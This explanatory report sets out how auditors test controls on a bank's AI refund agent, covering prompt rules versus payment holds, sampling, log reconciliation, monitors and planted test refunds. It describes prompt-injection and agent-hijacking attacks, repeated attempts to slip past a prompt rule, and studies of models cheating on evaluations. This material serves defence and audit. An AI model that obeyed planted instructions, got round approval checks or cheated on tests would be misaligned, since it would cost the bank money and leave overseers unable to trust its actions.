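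To show that the rule reduced harm, the bank has to estimate what would have happened without it. It could ask a second team to investigate a sample of approved refunds, or slip in some requests it knows to be unjustified and count how many the approvers reject. It also has to count fraud through small refunds as well as large ones. Suppose fraud through large refunds falls from $40,000 a month to $5,000 after the rule takes effect, but the fraudsters switch to $480 claims and take $30,000 more a month that way. The $35,000 drop in large-refund fraud then saves the bank only $5,000 a month.

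Displacement can also make the approvers look worse than they are. If the rule deters people from making large false claims, the staff will have few to reject, so a low rejection rate may mean the rule is working. The bank would need evidence about both the requests and the losses to tell whether the rule is deterring false claims or the staff are missing them.

### Is a sentence in the prompt a control?

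Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Never pay a refund above $500 unless an employee has approved it." The bank has to decide whether to list this instruction as a control.

There is a reasonable case for including the sentence as a control. It is meant to prevent a specified harm and probably changes how the agent behaves. Companies count written instructions to employees as controls, even though employees sometimes forget or ignore them. The PCAOB counts policies on significant business risks as controls, and accepts that some controls have an important but indirect effect. The bank can also test the sentence by giving the agent thousands of sample complaints. If the agent disobeyed it once in every 1,000 large refunds, 12 of the 12,000 would go out unapproved. Many managers would tolerate that failure rate in a human team.

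One argument against relying on a policy in the prompt is that a fraudster can deliberately look for failures. A failure rate of one in 1,000 might describe honest customers, but a fraudster can keep changing his wording. If each attempt had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give him about a 63% chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.999^1000), and he could reuse whatever worked. FINOS takes this side, describing a policy in the prompt as guidance rather than enforcement.

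The sentence also depends on the model it is supposed to restrain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action, and uses "action control" for limits that apply at the moment of action. In those terms, the sentence works on the agent's decision, while the hold works on its action. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues from the law that an organisation must restrict what an agent can do by technical means, because policies for reviewing its decisions are not enough.

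Software carries out the sentence, but that alone doesn't make it an automated control. Under AS 2201, automated controls are generally expected to carry less risk than controls that depend on a person, if the company's general IT controls are effective. That makes sense for a hold that applies the same test to every payment, but a language model applies a sentence less consistently, even before its supplier updates the model. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how AI differs from standard automation and how that difference may affect auditors' risk assessments.

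The PCAOB's definition of design effectiveness assumes that whoever performs a control is competent to do so. A model isn't competent to enforce a rule against a stranger if that stranger's email can persuade it to break the rule. The design otherwise seems sound, because no large refund would go out unapproved if the agent always did what the sentence says.

The sentence is therefore a control, but far too weak to enforce the $500 limit. The bank may list it only alongside the hold. Other instructions are harder to replace. "Ask for a receipt if the customer's story doesn't match the transactions" requires judging what an email means, which a fixed rule about amounts can't do. The prompt may be the best place for that instruction. If it stays there, the bank should record it as a weak control, measure how often the agent follows it, and have staff check a sample of the resulting refunds.

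### Can governance become a performance?

Reed and colleagues, legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London, worry that governance of agents will become "a performative exercise". They describe governance as four tasks: identifying risks, adding safeguards, monitoring for failures and making improvements. Each requires some knowledge of how the system behaves, but an agent's actions are hard to predict and its explanations are unreliable. An organisation could complete the paperwork for all four tasks without gaining much control over the agent.

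They make a related criticism of the EU AI Act. A regulator can verify that a company ran tests, wrote documents and reported incidents without judging whether any of this made the system safer. The value of these checks then depends on how well legislators guessed which processes would prevent harm.

An agent's unreliable explanations weaken some controls more than others. An auditor can test the hold by comparing payments with approvals, without knowing why the agent requested each payment. The explanations are a serious problem for a committee that meets each month to review the agent's refunds by reading them, because it could keep thorough minutes and still learn nothing useful.

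Defenders of documentation can reply that auditors can't test a control without it. An auditor needs a stated objective to judge a design, and a stated rule to recognise a deviation. Reed and colleagues themselves cite a review of online services' mandatory risk assessments by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Ofcom found that many services left out important information about governance and didn't clearly say who was responsible for the assessment. If the bank made the same omission, an auditor could not tell whether the employees approving refunds had the authority.

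This reply is right that a clear rule is needed, but it doesn't justify paperwork in general. AS 2201 allows for less formal records at smaller companies, where an auditor can combine questions with observation or perform the control again. Under the standard, some controls, such as management's operating style, may also leave no documents.

Companies also have an incentive to keep few records. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring gives a regulator evidence of a company's failures, while minimal monitoring lets the company plead ignorance. A bank might therefore write detailed policies but keep few logs. Its policy that employees approve large refunds would read the same whether or not they did, so an auditor would need the payment and approval records to find the 66 refunds that went out during the outage.

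## How does an auditor test a control on an agent?

Suppose the one-day outage of the bank's approval service, which let 66 large refunds leave without approval, fell on 12 March. An auditor who arrives in July doesn't know this, and the bank's managers may not know it either. To judge whether the approval rule operated from January to June, the auditor takes seven steps:

1. Fix the scope and the period.
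2. Restate the control as a criterion that any single event either meets or fails.
3. Obtain the full population of events to which the control should have applied.
4. Choose a method of testing them.
5. Record each deviation.
6. Find its cause.
7. Reach a conclusion.

### From a rule to a criterion

The test covers the refund agent, the payment system, the approval service and the employees who approve refunds, from 1 January to 30 June. It excludes refunds of $500 or less because the rule doesn't apply to them, so even a perfect result would give no assurance about the fraudster's $480 claims. Because people may want to defend a result once they have one, the auditor should record the scope, the period and this limitation before testing starts.

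The control "An employee must approve any refund above $500" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which employees can approve refunds, or whether an approval for $600 covers a payment of $900. The auditor might restate it as "Before each refund above $500 left the bank, an employee who was authorised on that day approved that amount for that customer." Anyone with the right records can then check whether a given refund complied.

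SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022) contains procedures for assessing the controls in NIST's general catalogue. The procedures break each control into determination statements, which the assessor decides one at a time. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. Its worked example, a least-privilege requirement for privileged accounts such as an administrator's, has three statements: the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, only those people hold them, and they use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. An assessor can't decide the second statement if the organisation hasn't defined who may hold the accounts.

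The bank's rule breaks down in the same way:

- The bank has defined which employees may approve large refunds.
- The payment system holds each large refund until it receives an approval.
- An employee on the list gave each approval before the payment.
- The amount and the customer in the approval match those in the payment.
- The agent cannot approve refunds or change the hold.

The auditor gives each statement one of two findings. "Satisfied" means the result is fully acceptable. "Other than satisfied" means either that something may be wrong or that the auditor couldn't get enough information to decide. If the bank has lost its approval records for February, the auditor can't show that anyone broke the rule, but the finding is still "other than satisfied". This reduces the advantage that Reed and colleagues saw in keeping few records.

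The two findings don't show how serious a problem is. An auditor records both one missing approval and a hold that never worked as "other than satisfied", so a reader who sees only a count of findings can't tell which the bank has. According to *800-53a*, an online summary of the standard, the organisation's senior leaders weigh the risk after the assessment, and the failure of one control may leave the overall protection intact.

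### Finding every refund

To test whether refunds were approved, an auditor should pick them from the payments ledger, the bank's record of the money that left, and look for the approval that matches each one. A refund that skipped approval may have left no entry in the approval log, so an auditor who picks 60 refunds from that log could find 60 approvals even if the bank had paid thousands of others without approval.

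The auditor also has to reconcile the approval log with the ledger before relying on the log. Suppose the ledger lists 12,000 large refunds and the log lists 11,934, each with a proper approval. A manager could truthfully report that 100% of logged refunds had approval, even though the 66 refunds of 12 March are missing from the log. The auditor can detect that entries are missing by comparing the two totals.

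Equal totals would not prove that the log is complete, because it could lack 66 refunds and contain 66 duplicates created when the software retried a request. The auditor therefore matches individual transaction numbers in both directions. A payment with no log entry may be an unapproved refund, while a log entry with no payment may be a refund that the bank approved but never sent. The auditor should also check the ledger, for example against the payment network's statements. Someone may also have recorded a few refunds as "goodwill credits", which a search for refunds above $500 would miss.

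Some controls have no ready-made population. The bank's prompt tells the agent to ask for a receipt if a customer's story doesn't match the transactions, but no system records these mismatches. The auditor has to read a sample of all the complaints and judge in which cases the agent should have asked, so even the number of times this control should have operated is an estimate.

### Examine, interview and test

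In SP 800-53A, Ross and Pillitteri define three assessment methods. Examining means reviewing, inspecting or analysing something, such as a policy, a setting or a log. Interviewing means talking with individuals or groups. Testing means running a mechanism or an activity under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. For their least-privilege example, they suggest examining configuration settings and audit records, interviewing system administrators, and testing the software that enforces the privileges. They don't require a set number of methods, so the assessor has to choose.

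The three methods can produce different results for the same question. The auditor asks the refunds manager what happens when the approval service is down, and she says that payments wait. The auditor then examines the payment system's settings and finds one that releases a payment after ten minutes without a response. To find out what actually happens, the auditor switches off the approval service in a copy of the system and requests a $900 refund. The copy must have the same settings as the live system, or the result may not apply to the live system. The interview is still useful, because an operator might mention in passing that the service failed in March.

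*800-53a* also grades each method's depth and coverage as basic, focused or comprehensive. Depth is how rigorous the work is, and coverage is how much of the system or how many people it includes. A comprehensive test draws on detailed knowledge of the design, including source code. "We tested the hold" could therefore describe one $900 request or a week spent with the payment software's code, so a reader needs to know the grades before relying on it.

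### How strong is each kind of evidence?

The next table applies the PCAOB's ranking of tests to the refund agent. It splits inspection in two because a single approval record is much weaker evidence than a reconciled set of records.

| Evidence, weakest first | Example at the bank | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A manager's statement | "Staff approve every large refund" | She may be describing the policy, and may not know about 12 March |
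| Observation | The auditor watches employees approve refunds for a morning | People take more care when someone is watching |
| An approval record | A name and a time beside a $900 refund | Someone else may have used the login, or the employee may not have read the request |
| Records from separate systems | The auditor matches the ledger with the approval log | Both systems may have copied the same wrong information |
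| Re-performance | The auditor requests a $900 refund and tries to get it paid without approval | It covers only the conditions that the auditor thought of |

The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organisation for public-company auditors, warns that verifying a reviewer's sign-off provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. An auditor typically has to look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate significant differences, and how they reached a conclusion. If the bank's rule requires employees to compare each request with the customer's transactions, the auditor needs some trace of the comparison, such as a record of the transactions that the employee opened. The auditor needs a different test to find out whether employees would catch a bad request.

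An agent's trace is a kind of evidence that auditors of human staff don't encounter. It might include the sentence "A manager has approved this refund." The model generated that sentence and may have copied it from the fraudster's email, so it belongs at the bottom of the table or below it. An approval record in the payment system is much better evidence, provided the agent can't create or change it.

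The ranking also depends on the period in question. A $900 test in July is strong evidence about the hold that month, but for March, the records from March are better evidence. To support a claim about six months, the auditor needs both the test and the records.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps

Auditors who use the AI Controls Matrix can start from published steps for each control. The Cloud Security Alliance released these steps for version 1.1 on 22 June 2026, in separate sets for different roles. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) fits the bank, which built its own agent on a rented model. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for organisations that use AI products from others, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) is for companies that run the platforms between models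 and business systems.

Control AIS-11 requires an organisation to set security boundaries for its agents. An auditor who applied the six steps for application providers to the refund agent would do the following:

1. Obtain the approved list of what the agent may do and which interfaces it may call. At the bank, these are searches, refunds and replies.
2. Verify that technical measures enforce the list. The auditor could read the settings, or use the agent's credential to request a change of address and see whether the bank's systems refuse.
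3. Review the defences against text that tries to reprogram the agent.
4. Inspect the logs for unauthorised actions and unapproved tool calls, and confirm that someone investigates them.
5. Evaluate whether people can override the agent, or must confirm its actions, in sensitive areas.
6. Assess whether the bank uses what it learns from violations to update the boundaries.

These steps combine documents with technical evidence, and steps 2 and 4 could expose a real failure. But they include no sample size and no check that the log is complete. The agent made 6,000,000 tool calls in the period, so an auditor can't read them all and has to decide what to search for. Step 5 comes closest to testing the approval rule. A pass would show that the bank has built an approval step, but not whether it worked on 12 March.

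The steps for AIS-13, which concerns running AI tools in isolated environments, are a better model. The auditor interviews the people responsible, then obtains an inventory of the tools, plugins and agents with access to systems. The auditor checks the inventory against other records, such as architecture diagrams and security reports, because an unlisted tool would otherwise escape the audit. The auditor then groups the items by risk, picks a representative sample and inspects how each one is isolated. However, for the item called "security boundary testing", the auditor only reads other people's test reports. An auditor could follow the same order for AIS-11 and add some tests.

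The audit steps for other controls are weaker. IAM-18 limits agents to the tools they need for the task. Its six steps for application providers cover policies, who may configure agents, separation of duties, credentials, log reviews and emergency overrides, but none has the auditor compare the tools an agent can use with those it needs. The bank might therefore pass all six even if its agent could also open loans. The steps for GRC-15, on human supervision, have the auditor confirm that oversight processes exist, comply with the rules and are in use, but don't have the auditor sample approvals.

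The gap is wider in the guidelines for AI customers, where the steps for AIS-11 cover an acceptable-use policy, staff training, a process for approving tools, monitoring of employees' use, and vendor documents. If the bank had bought a finished refund agent, its auditor would mostly read paperwork, although a wrong payment would cost just as much. The customer steps for IAM-18 cover consent preferences, identity mapping and anonymisation. They probably belong to another control, and an auditor who followed them would not learn which tools the agent can use.

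The customer guidelines are better for AIS-15, the control for keeping instructions separate from data. The auditor can define the population as all prompts in a given period, verify that it is complete, and examine a sample. Where applicable, the auditor also analyses how the model responds to test prompts that try to override its instructions.

The Cloud Security Alliance and NIST also treat missing information differently in at least one case. Under the Alliance's LOG-08, which covers removing sensitive data from logs, an auditor whom company policy bars from examining the logs may cite the policy and skip that step, or look at a test environment. Under NIST's SP 800-53A, an assessor who couldn't see enough to decide would record "other than satisfied". NIST's rule is safer for the refund agent, because a bank should not be able to pass by refusing to show its logs.

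### What 60 clean refunds prove

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items in a class of transactions. Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the 12,000 large refunds at random and finds a proper approval for each. The deviation rate in the sample is zero, but the rate among all 12,000 may be higher.

If a fraction *p* of the refunds lacked approval, the chance that one randomly chosen refund had approval would be 1 − *p*. The chance that all 60 did would be about (1 − *p*)^60. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be as unlikely as 5%:

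(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The 95% upper bound is 4.9%, so the sample is consistent with up to about 584 unapproved refunds out of 12,000, though it is not evidence that there were any. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 4.9%, fewer than one in 20 random samples of 60 would contain no unapproved refunds.

If the auditor finds one deviation, the calculation uses the chance of finding either none or one. Setting (1 − *p*)^60 + 60*p*(1 − *p*)^59 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 7.7%.

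| Refunds sampled | Deviations found | 95% upper bound | Equivalent out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 1,355 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 584 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 920 |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | 120 |

The size of the population makes little difference. A clean sample of 60 from only 1,200 refunds would give a bound of about 4.8%. So an auditor can't justify a sample of 25 by pointing out that the bank is small.

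The PCAOB has auditors choose a sample size by considering the deviation rate they could tolerate, the rate they expect, and the risk they can accept of trusting a control too much. If the auditor can tolerate 5%, a sample of 60 is just large enough, provided it contains no deviations. That 5% would be 600 of the large refunds. Such a rate might be tolerable for a form that staff fill in by hand, but it is hard to defend for software that should stop every payment. The tolerable rate can matter more than the formula, so the auditor should choose it before seeing any results.

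A sample can make a control look worse or better than it is. The PCAOB treats the first risk as a matter of efficiency, since the auditor may do extra work that proves unnecessary. The second risk is more dangerous because the auditor then relies on a control that doesn't work.

A random sample of 60 refunds with no failures is decent evidence that the control did not fail widely, but it can easily miss a failure confined to one day. A sample of that size has about a 72% chance of containing none of the 66 refunds from 12 March. The auditor would need to sample about 530 refunds for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

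The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The selection is random. If the refunds manager chooses the 60, or the auditor takes the first 60 in January, the formula doesn't apply.
- The population is complete. A sample from the approval log can't support a conclusion about refunds that never reached the log.
- The process is stable, if the auditor wants to apply the result to a shorter or later period. A random sample from all six months gives a valid bound for those six months as a whole, even if the failures cluster on one day. It doesn't give the same bound for March alone or for July.

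The auditor must also be able to recognise a deviation. If 20 of the 60 approvals came from an employee who had lost her authority in February, an auditor with an out-of-date list of authorised approvers would count those 20 as valid.

### When the auditor can test all 12,000

If the ledger and the approval log share a transaction number, the auditor can write a short query that compares every refund with its approval. The log has to record who approved each refund, for which customer, for how much and when. The auditor also needs a dated list of authorised employees.

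The ledger and the log must also have synchronised clocks. If the ledger shows a payment at 14:01 and the log shows its approval at 14:02, either the payment was made before it was approved or one of the clocks is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance has separate controls for clock synchronisation (LOG-06) and for protecting logs from alteration (LOG-10). An auditor who plans to rely on the query should check both controls first.

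If the records are complete and reliable, the query is better than any sample because it removes sampling error and would find all 66 refunds. But if the auditor ran it on the approval log without reconciling the log with the ledger, it would test 11,934 refunds and find nothing wrong. That result would be more misleading than a sample of 60, because readers told that every refund was tested would have no reason to doubt it.

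The query can compare only what the systems recorded, so it can't show whether the named employee really gave the approval or opened the customer's transactions before giving it. Checking those things takes a person's time, so the auditor can do it for a sample of 60 and use the software to match amounts and dates.

If the payment software applies the same hold rule to every refund, the auditor can test each kind of case once: $500, $501, an approval from an unauthorised employee, and a request while the approval service is down. The auditor then checks that nobody changed the software or its settings during the period. The auditor could learn more about the hold this way than from 60 ordinary refunds, which might not include an outage. Testing each case once works poorly for an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the model's behaviour varies.

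### From a deviation to a conclusion

Suppose the sample includes one of the 66, a $740 refund paid on 12 March with no recorded approval. The auditor writes down the transaction, what should have happened, what did happen and the evidence for each. A manager may say that an employee approved it by phone, but without a record of that approval, the refund remains a deviation. The auditor should not replace it in the sample with another refund, because replacing deviations would hide the control's failures.

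The cause determines where else the auditor looks. If an employee had found a way around the hold, the auditor would check her other refunds, or if the log had lost an entry, look for other gaps. Here, the system's history shows that the approval service was down, so the auditor checks every large refund from that day and looks for other outages.

One deviation in a sample of 60 would suggest about 200 unapproved refunds among the 12,000, with an upper bound of 920. The auditor can replace that estimate with a count of 66 by tracing the outage and matching the rest of the ledger with the approvals. Without that matching, the outage would explain those 66 but would not rule out failures with some other cause.

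NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* gives the purpose of an assessment as determining whether controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome. The word "effective" alone doesn't show which of these the auditor found. The auditor could let readers judge for themselves by reporting the result in detail: "From 1 January to 30 June, authorised employees approved 11,934 of 12,000 refunds above $500 before payment. The other 66 were paid without approval on 12 March, when the approval service was down." The finding is "other than satisfied" for the statement that the system holds each large refund. An auditor working to the PCAOB's standard might still call the control effective, because that standard allows for some deviations.

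If the bank repairs the hold before the final report, the assessor tests it again, according to *800-53a*. The result for March still stands.

### Changing models

The auditor needs a dated history of whatever carries out the control. The payment software and its settings carry out the hold, so a new model should not affect it. The instruction to ask for a receipt depends on the model, the prompt and the tools, so the auditor needs the history of all three.

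Suppose the supplier updated the model two weeks before the end of June. A random sample of 60 complaints from the whole period would include only about five that the new model handled. If the agent followed the instruction in all five, the 95% upper bound on the new model's failure rate would still be about 45%. The auditor should therefore take a separate sample for each version. The supplier may have withdrawn the old version, in which case the auditor cannot perform the control again on it and has only the records.

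The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors of application providers check for logs that carry the deployment version. Under its guidelines for customers, auditors also check that the customer has documented which model versions are in production, and ask in interviews how the customer maintains assurance after a provider updates a model. These steps are sensible, but the bank's own version tag changes only when the bank deploys something, so it stays the same if the supplier updates the model without notice. The bank should also record any version identifier that the supplier returns with each response, and ask for a contract term requiring notice of updates.

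### Shared identities

If the refund agent and a developer's script use the same credential, the log will show one name for both, and the auditor can't tell which of them requested a refund. Shared logins among the approvers are worse, because an approval from "refunds-team" might have come from an authorised employee or a temporary worker, and the auditor can't decide whether it met the criterion. The finding is then "other than satisfied", even if every approval was sound.

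The worst case is an agent that runs under an employee's login. It could then request a refund and approve it, and the records would show an authorised employee's name. The auditor can ask for a list of every person and program that holds each credential, but people who share logins may not admit it. The auditor can also check the timing of approvals. An approval made two seconds after the request, or at 3 a.m. by someone who works days, deserves a closer look.

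IAM-12, the matrix's control on unique identities, covers part of this. Under its steps for application providers, the auditor verifies that each user has a unique identifier, or that the organisation can trace activity to a specific individual. The bank's auditor should apply the same test to each agent and script.

### Actions passed between agents

Suppose the bank later divides the work among three agents. One reads complaints, another decides on refunds, and a third sends requests to the payment system. The payment log would show only the third agent. If the fraudster's email deceived the first agent, the auditor would have to trace the refund back through two handoffs to find out.

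Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable record, which they call decision–action lineage, that links the source data to the decision, the action and its effects. It includes an entry for each handoff between agents. The bank could give each complaint a number that every agent must pass on. The auditor could then pick refunds from the ledger and try to trace each one back to the customer's email.

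Small gaps add up along such a chain. If each of three records is present for 98% of refunds, and the gaps are independent, the chain is complete for about 94% of them (0.98^3). Out of 12,000 refunds, there would be about 706 that the auditor could not trace. Each agent's log might look nearly complete when its owner checks it alone, so the auditor should measure the whole chain.

### Logs without an authoriser

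Under LOG-09, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors look for four fields in log entries: event type, timestamp, actor and source. An entry such as "refund, $900, refund agent, payment gateway, 14:02" contains all four. Auditors also check for missing entries and for identifiers that connect related actions. The steps don't include checking whether the log records who authorised an action, so a bank could meet this standard and still be unable to show that anyone approved a refund.

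The auditor needs to know who approved the refund, when they approved it, and the exact amount and customer they approved. A field that contains only "approved: yes" is not enough. An employee might approve $600, and the agent might then request $900 under the same approval number because of an error or a planted instruction. The payment system should reject the request because the amounts differ. The auditor can test this by approving a $600 refund and then requesting $900 under that approval.

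## How are filters, monitors and human approval tested?

The payment system applies the same rule to every refund until someone changes it. Filters, monitors and human reviewers are less consistent, and can operate every time but still fail at their purpose. A filter can scan and log every email the agent receives and still miss the one from the fraudster. A monitor is software, often a second language model, that reads what an agent does and alerts staff to anything suspicious. It can read every action and still miss a suspicious one. An employee can open all 12,000 large refunds and approve some that the bank doesn't owe. The bank therefore has to measure how often each control catches what it should and how often it stops something harmless.

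### Detection, false alarms and precision

Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls a month, 100 of which are harmful, and a filter checks every call. The filter catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All calls | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

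The detection rate is the share of harmful calls that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags, 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are harmful, 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

Precision is this low because harmful calls are so rare. If a supplier tested the same filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless calls, the filter would raise 900 real alerts and ten false ones. The supplier could truthfully advertise 99% precision, but the bank would still get 111 false alarms for every real one. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the month's calls correctly, compared with 99.0% for this one.

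If the filter blocks whatever it flags, 9,999 legitimate calls fail each month. If staff instead spend three minutes checking each alert, they need about 504 hours a month, or roughly three full-time jobs. An employee who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time, which makes it hard to keep reading alerts carefully.

Most filters produce a score, and the bank chooses the score at which to flag a call. Suppose a less sensitive setting catches 70 of the 100 harmful calls, 20 fewer than before, and cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. Staff then have about 1,070 alerts to check, which saves 451 hours. If each extra miss is a $480 refund, the change costs the bank $9,600, so it saves money overall if an hour of staff time costs more than about $21. The same change would be harder to justify for a tool that could empty an account, because each miss could cost much more.

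### Counting what the filter missed

The bank can measure precision by investigating the alerts. The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody knows about the ten harmful calls the filter missed. Staff would have to read about 256,000 of the 989,911 unflagged calls, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of them. It is more practical to run the filter on calls the bank already knows are harmful.

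UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. Its researchers identified examples of cheating by hand, then checked how many the monitor missed. Because the monitor may miss others, they treat their published cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST used a similar tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed, so NIST warns that its figures reflect what the tool detected rather than how the models really behave.

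Estimates of how often models cheat can differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs individually and found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions. His figure is a share of passes, while NIST's is a share of all logs. Since models passed 41.5% of the time, his figure equals about 15% of all runs, some 50 times NIST's rate. He tested different models, so the detection method probably explains only part of the gap, but a bank would learn very little about either set of models by comparing the two headline figures.

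### Planting bad refunds

The bank can test its approvers in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers proposals that contain a material error and intercepting any they approve before it takes effect. It also lists evidence that is easier to collect, such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request.

At the bank, a tester writes 100 requests for refunds above $500 that the bank doesn't owe. Each contains a fault that a careful employee could find in the customer's records. Over six months, the tester mixes them with the 12,000 genuine requests, about one every two days, and the payment system blocks any that an employee approves. The approvers' manager shouldn't know which requests are tests, because a manager has a reason to drop hints when their own team is being tested.

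Suppose the approvers stop 82 of the 100 planted requests. Their estimated detection rate is 82%, but another 100 requests would probably give a slightly different number. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 73% to 89%. If they stopped 328 of 400, the interval would narrow to about 78% to 86%. The filter's 90% is uncertain for the same reason. If it was measured on 100 known-bad calls, the interval is 82% to 95%, and the filter could be missing 5 to 18 harmful calls a month.

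The 82% applies only to faults like the planted ones. Approvers may catch every refund to the wrong customer but few refunds that come with a fluent, false summary from the agent. A tester who plants only wrong-customer refunds would then overestimate how many faults approvers catch. It is better to plant several kinds of fault and report each separately, although with 20 of each the intervals are very wide.

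The test should also count genuine refunds that the approvers reject, since an approver who rejected everything would stop all 100 planted requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), language models acting as approvers refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test material, and without the flaw the rate was about 2%. The bank should therefore read the rejected requests before it blames the approvers.

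Staff will probably read more carefully when they know they are being tested. *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends that outside tests of an organisation's defences include both announced and unannounced exercises. An announced test measures what approvers can do when they are paying attention, while an unannounced one is closer to their normal work. If they did much better in the announced test, that would suggest that they know how to spot a bad refund but don't usually look, and more training would not fix that.

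### Evidence on approval fatigue

NIST and AWS both warn that people tend to approve requests by reflex, a problem older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2012 research in which few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed software, and 2010 research in which people accepted consent notices because they looked familiar. Agents add another difficulty because the action on the screen may not include the information needed to judge it. For example, a $700 refund can look reasonable to an employee who can't see that a colleague refunded the same purchase yesterday.

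In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time when supervising agents, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. These are self-reports and may understate the behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involve both). Incident reports leave out cases where approval worked, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

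*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on how people respond when an agent asks to do more than its task requires. Participants in the "human in the loop" condition approved 96 of 238 such requests (40.3%), and those in a condition called AUTO approved 46.1%. A third group wrote their own permission rules beforehand and approved 66.8% of the excessive requests that their rules referred back to them. This last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the rules had already filtered which requests the group saw. Even at the lowest of the three rates, people approved about two in five of the excessive requests they were shown. The bank's approvers have a narrower job and more practice at it, so they may do much better, which the bank can check with the planted refunds.

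Approvers also seem to be poor judges of their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents that wrote code containing hidden defects. The share of defects they found varied considerably between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. They ran tests and inspected output without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect. This is a problem for measures of approval that are easier to collect, such as time spent and screens opened. An employee who spends two minutes on each refund and opens three screens appears careful, but may never have opened the screen with the information needed to judge the refund.

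None of these figures measures fatigue in the strict sense of a fall in the same people's detection rate as approvals pile up. *Approve What, Exactly?* acknowledges that its fatigue model is an assumption. The bank could measure fatigue by planting half of its 100 requests early in shifts and half late. If the approvers stopped 45 of the 50 early requests and 37 of the 50 late ones, the detection rate would have fallen by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 31. That would be some evidence of fatigue, but the interval is too wide to show whether the problem is trivial or serious.

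The usual remedy is to ask people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways, such as bundling related actions into one decision, approving a whole plan at the start, and interrupting only when an agent tries to leave a restricted area. Whether they help depends on which questions are removed. In one simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the system asked only about amounts and new payees, and attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions the policy allowed without asking anyone accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The exact numbers depend on how much fatigue the simulation assumes, but the bank's $500 threshold leaves a similar gap. In a related payment scenario, the attack always succeeded without a limit on combined payments and never succeeded with one, which is encouraging for the bank's 30-day total.

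### New attacks make old results expire

A detection rate covers only the attacks used in the test, so it can quickly become outdated. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), clearly demonstrates this. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works in simulated settings, such as a bank, and encounters planted instructions in the material it reads. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

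The strongest attack already in the test hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks using a random selection of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same throughout, so a company that relied on the 11% figure when buying it would have underestimated its exposure from the start. The attacks also worked in the three settings the testers had not designed them for.

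Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25. The rate stopped short of 100% because the attacks failed nearly every time on some tasks. If every attempt had a 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always succeed. An average can therefore hide both tasks where attacks almost always succeed and tasks where they rarely do. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since sending a stranger a harmless email is a very different failure from sending him a customer's files.

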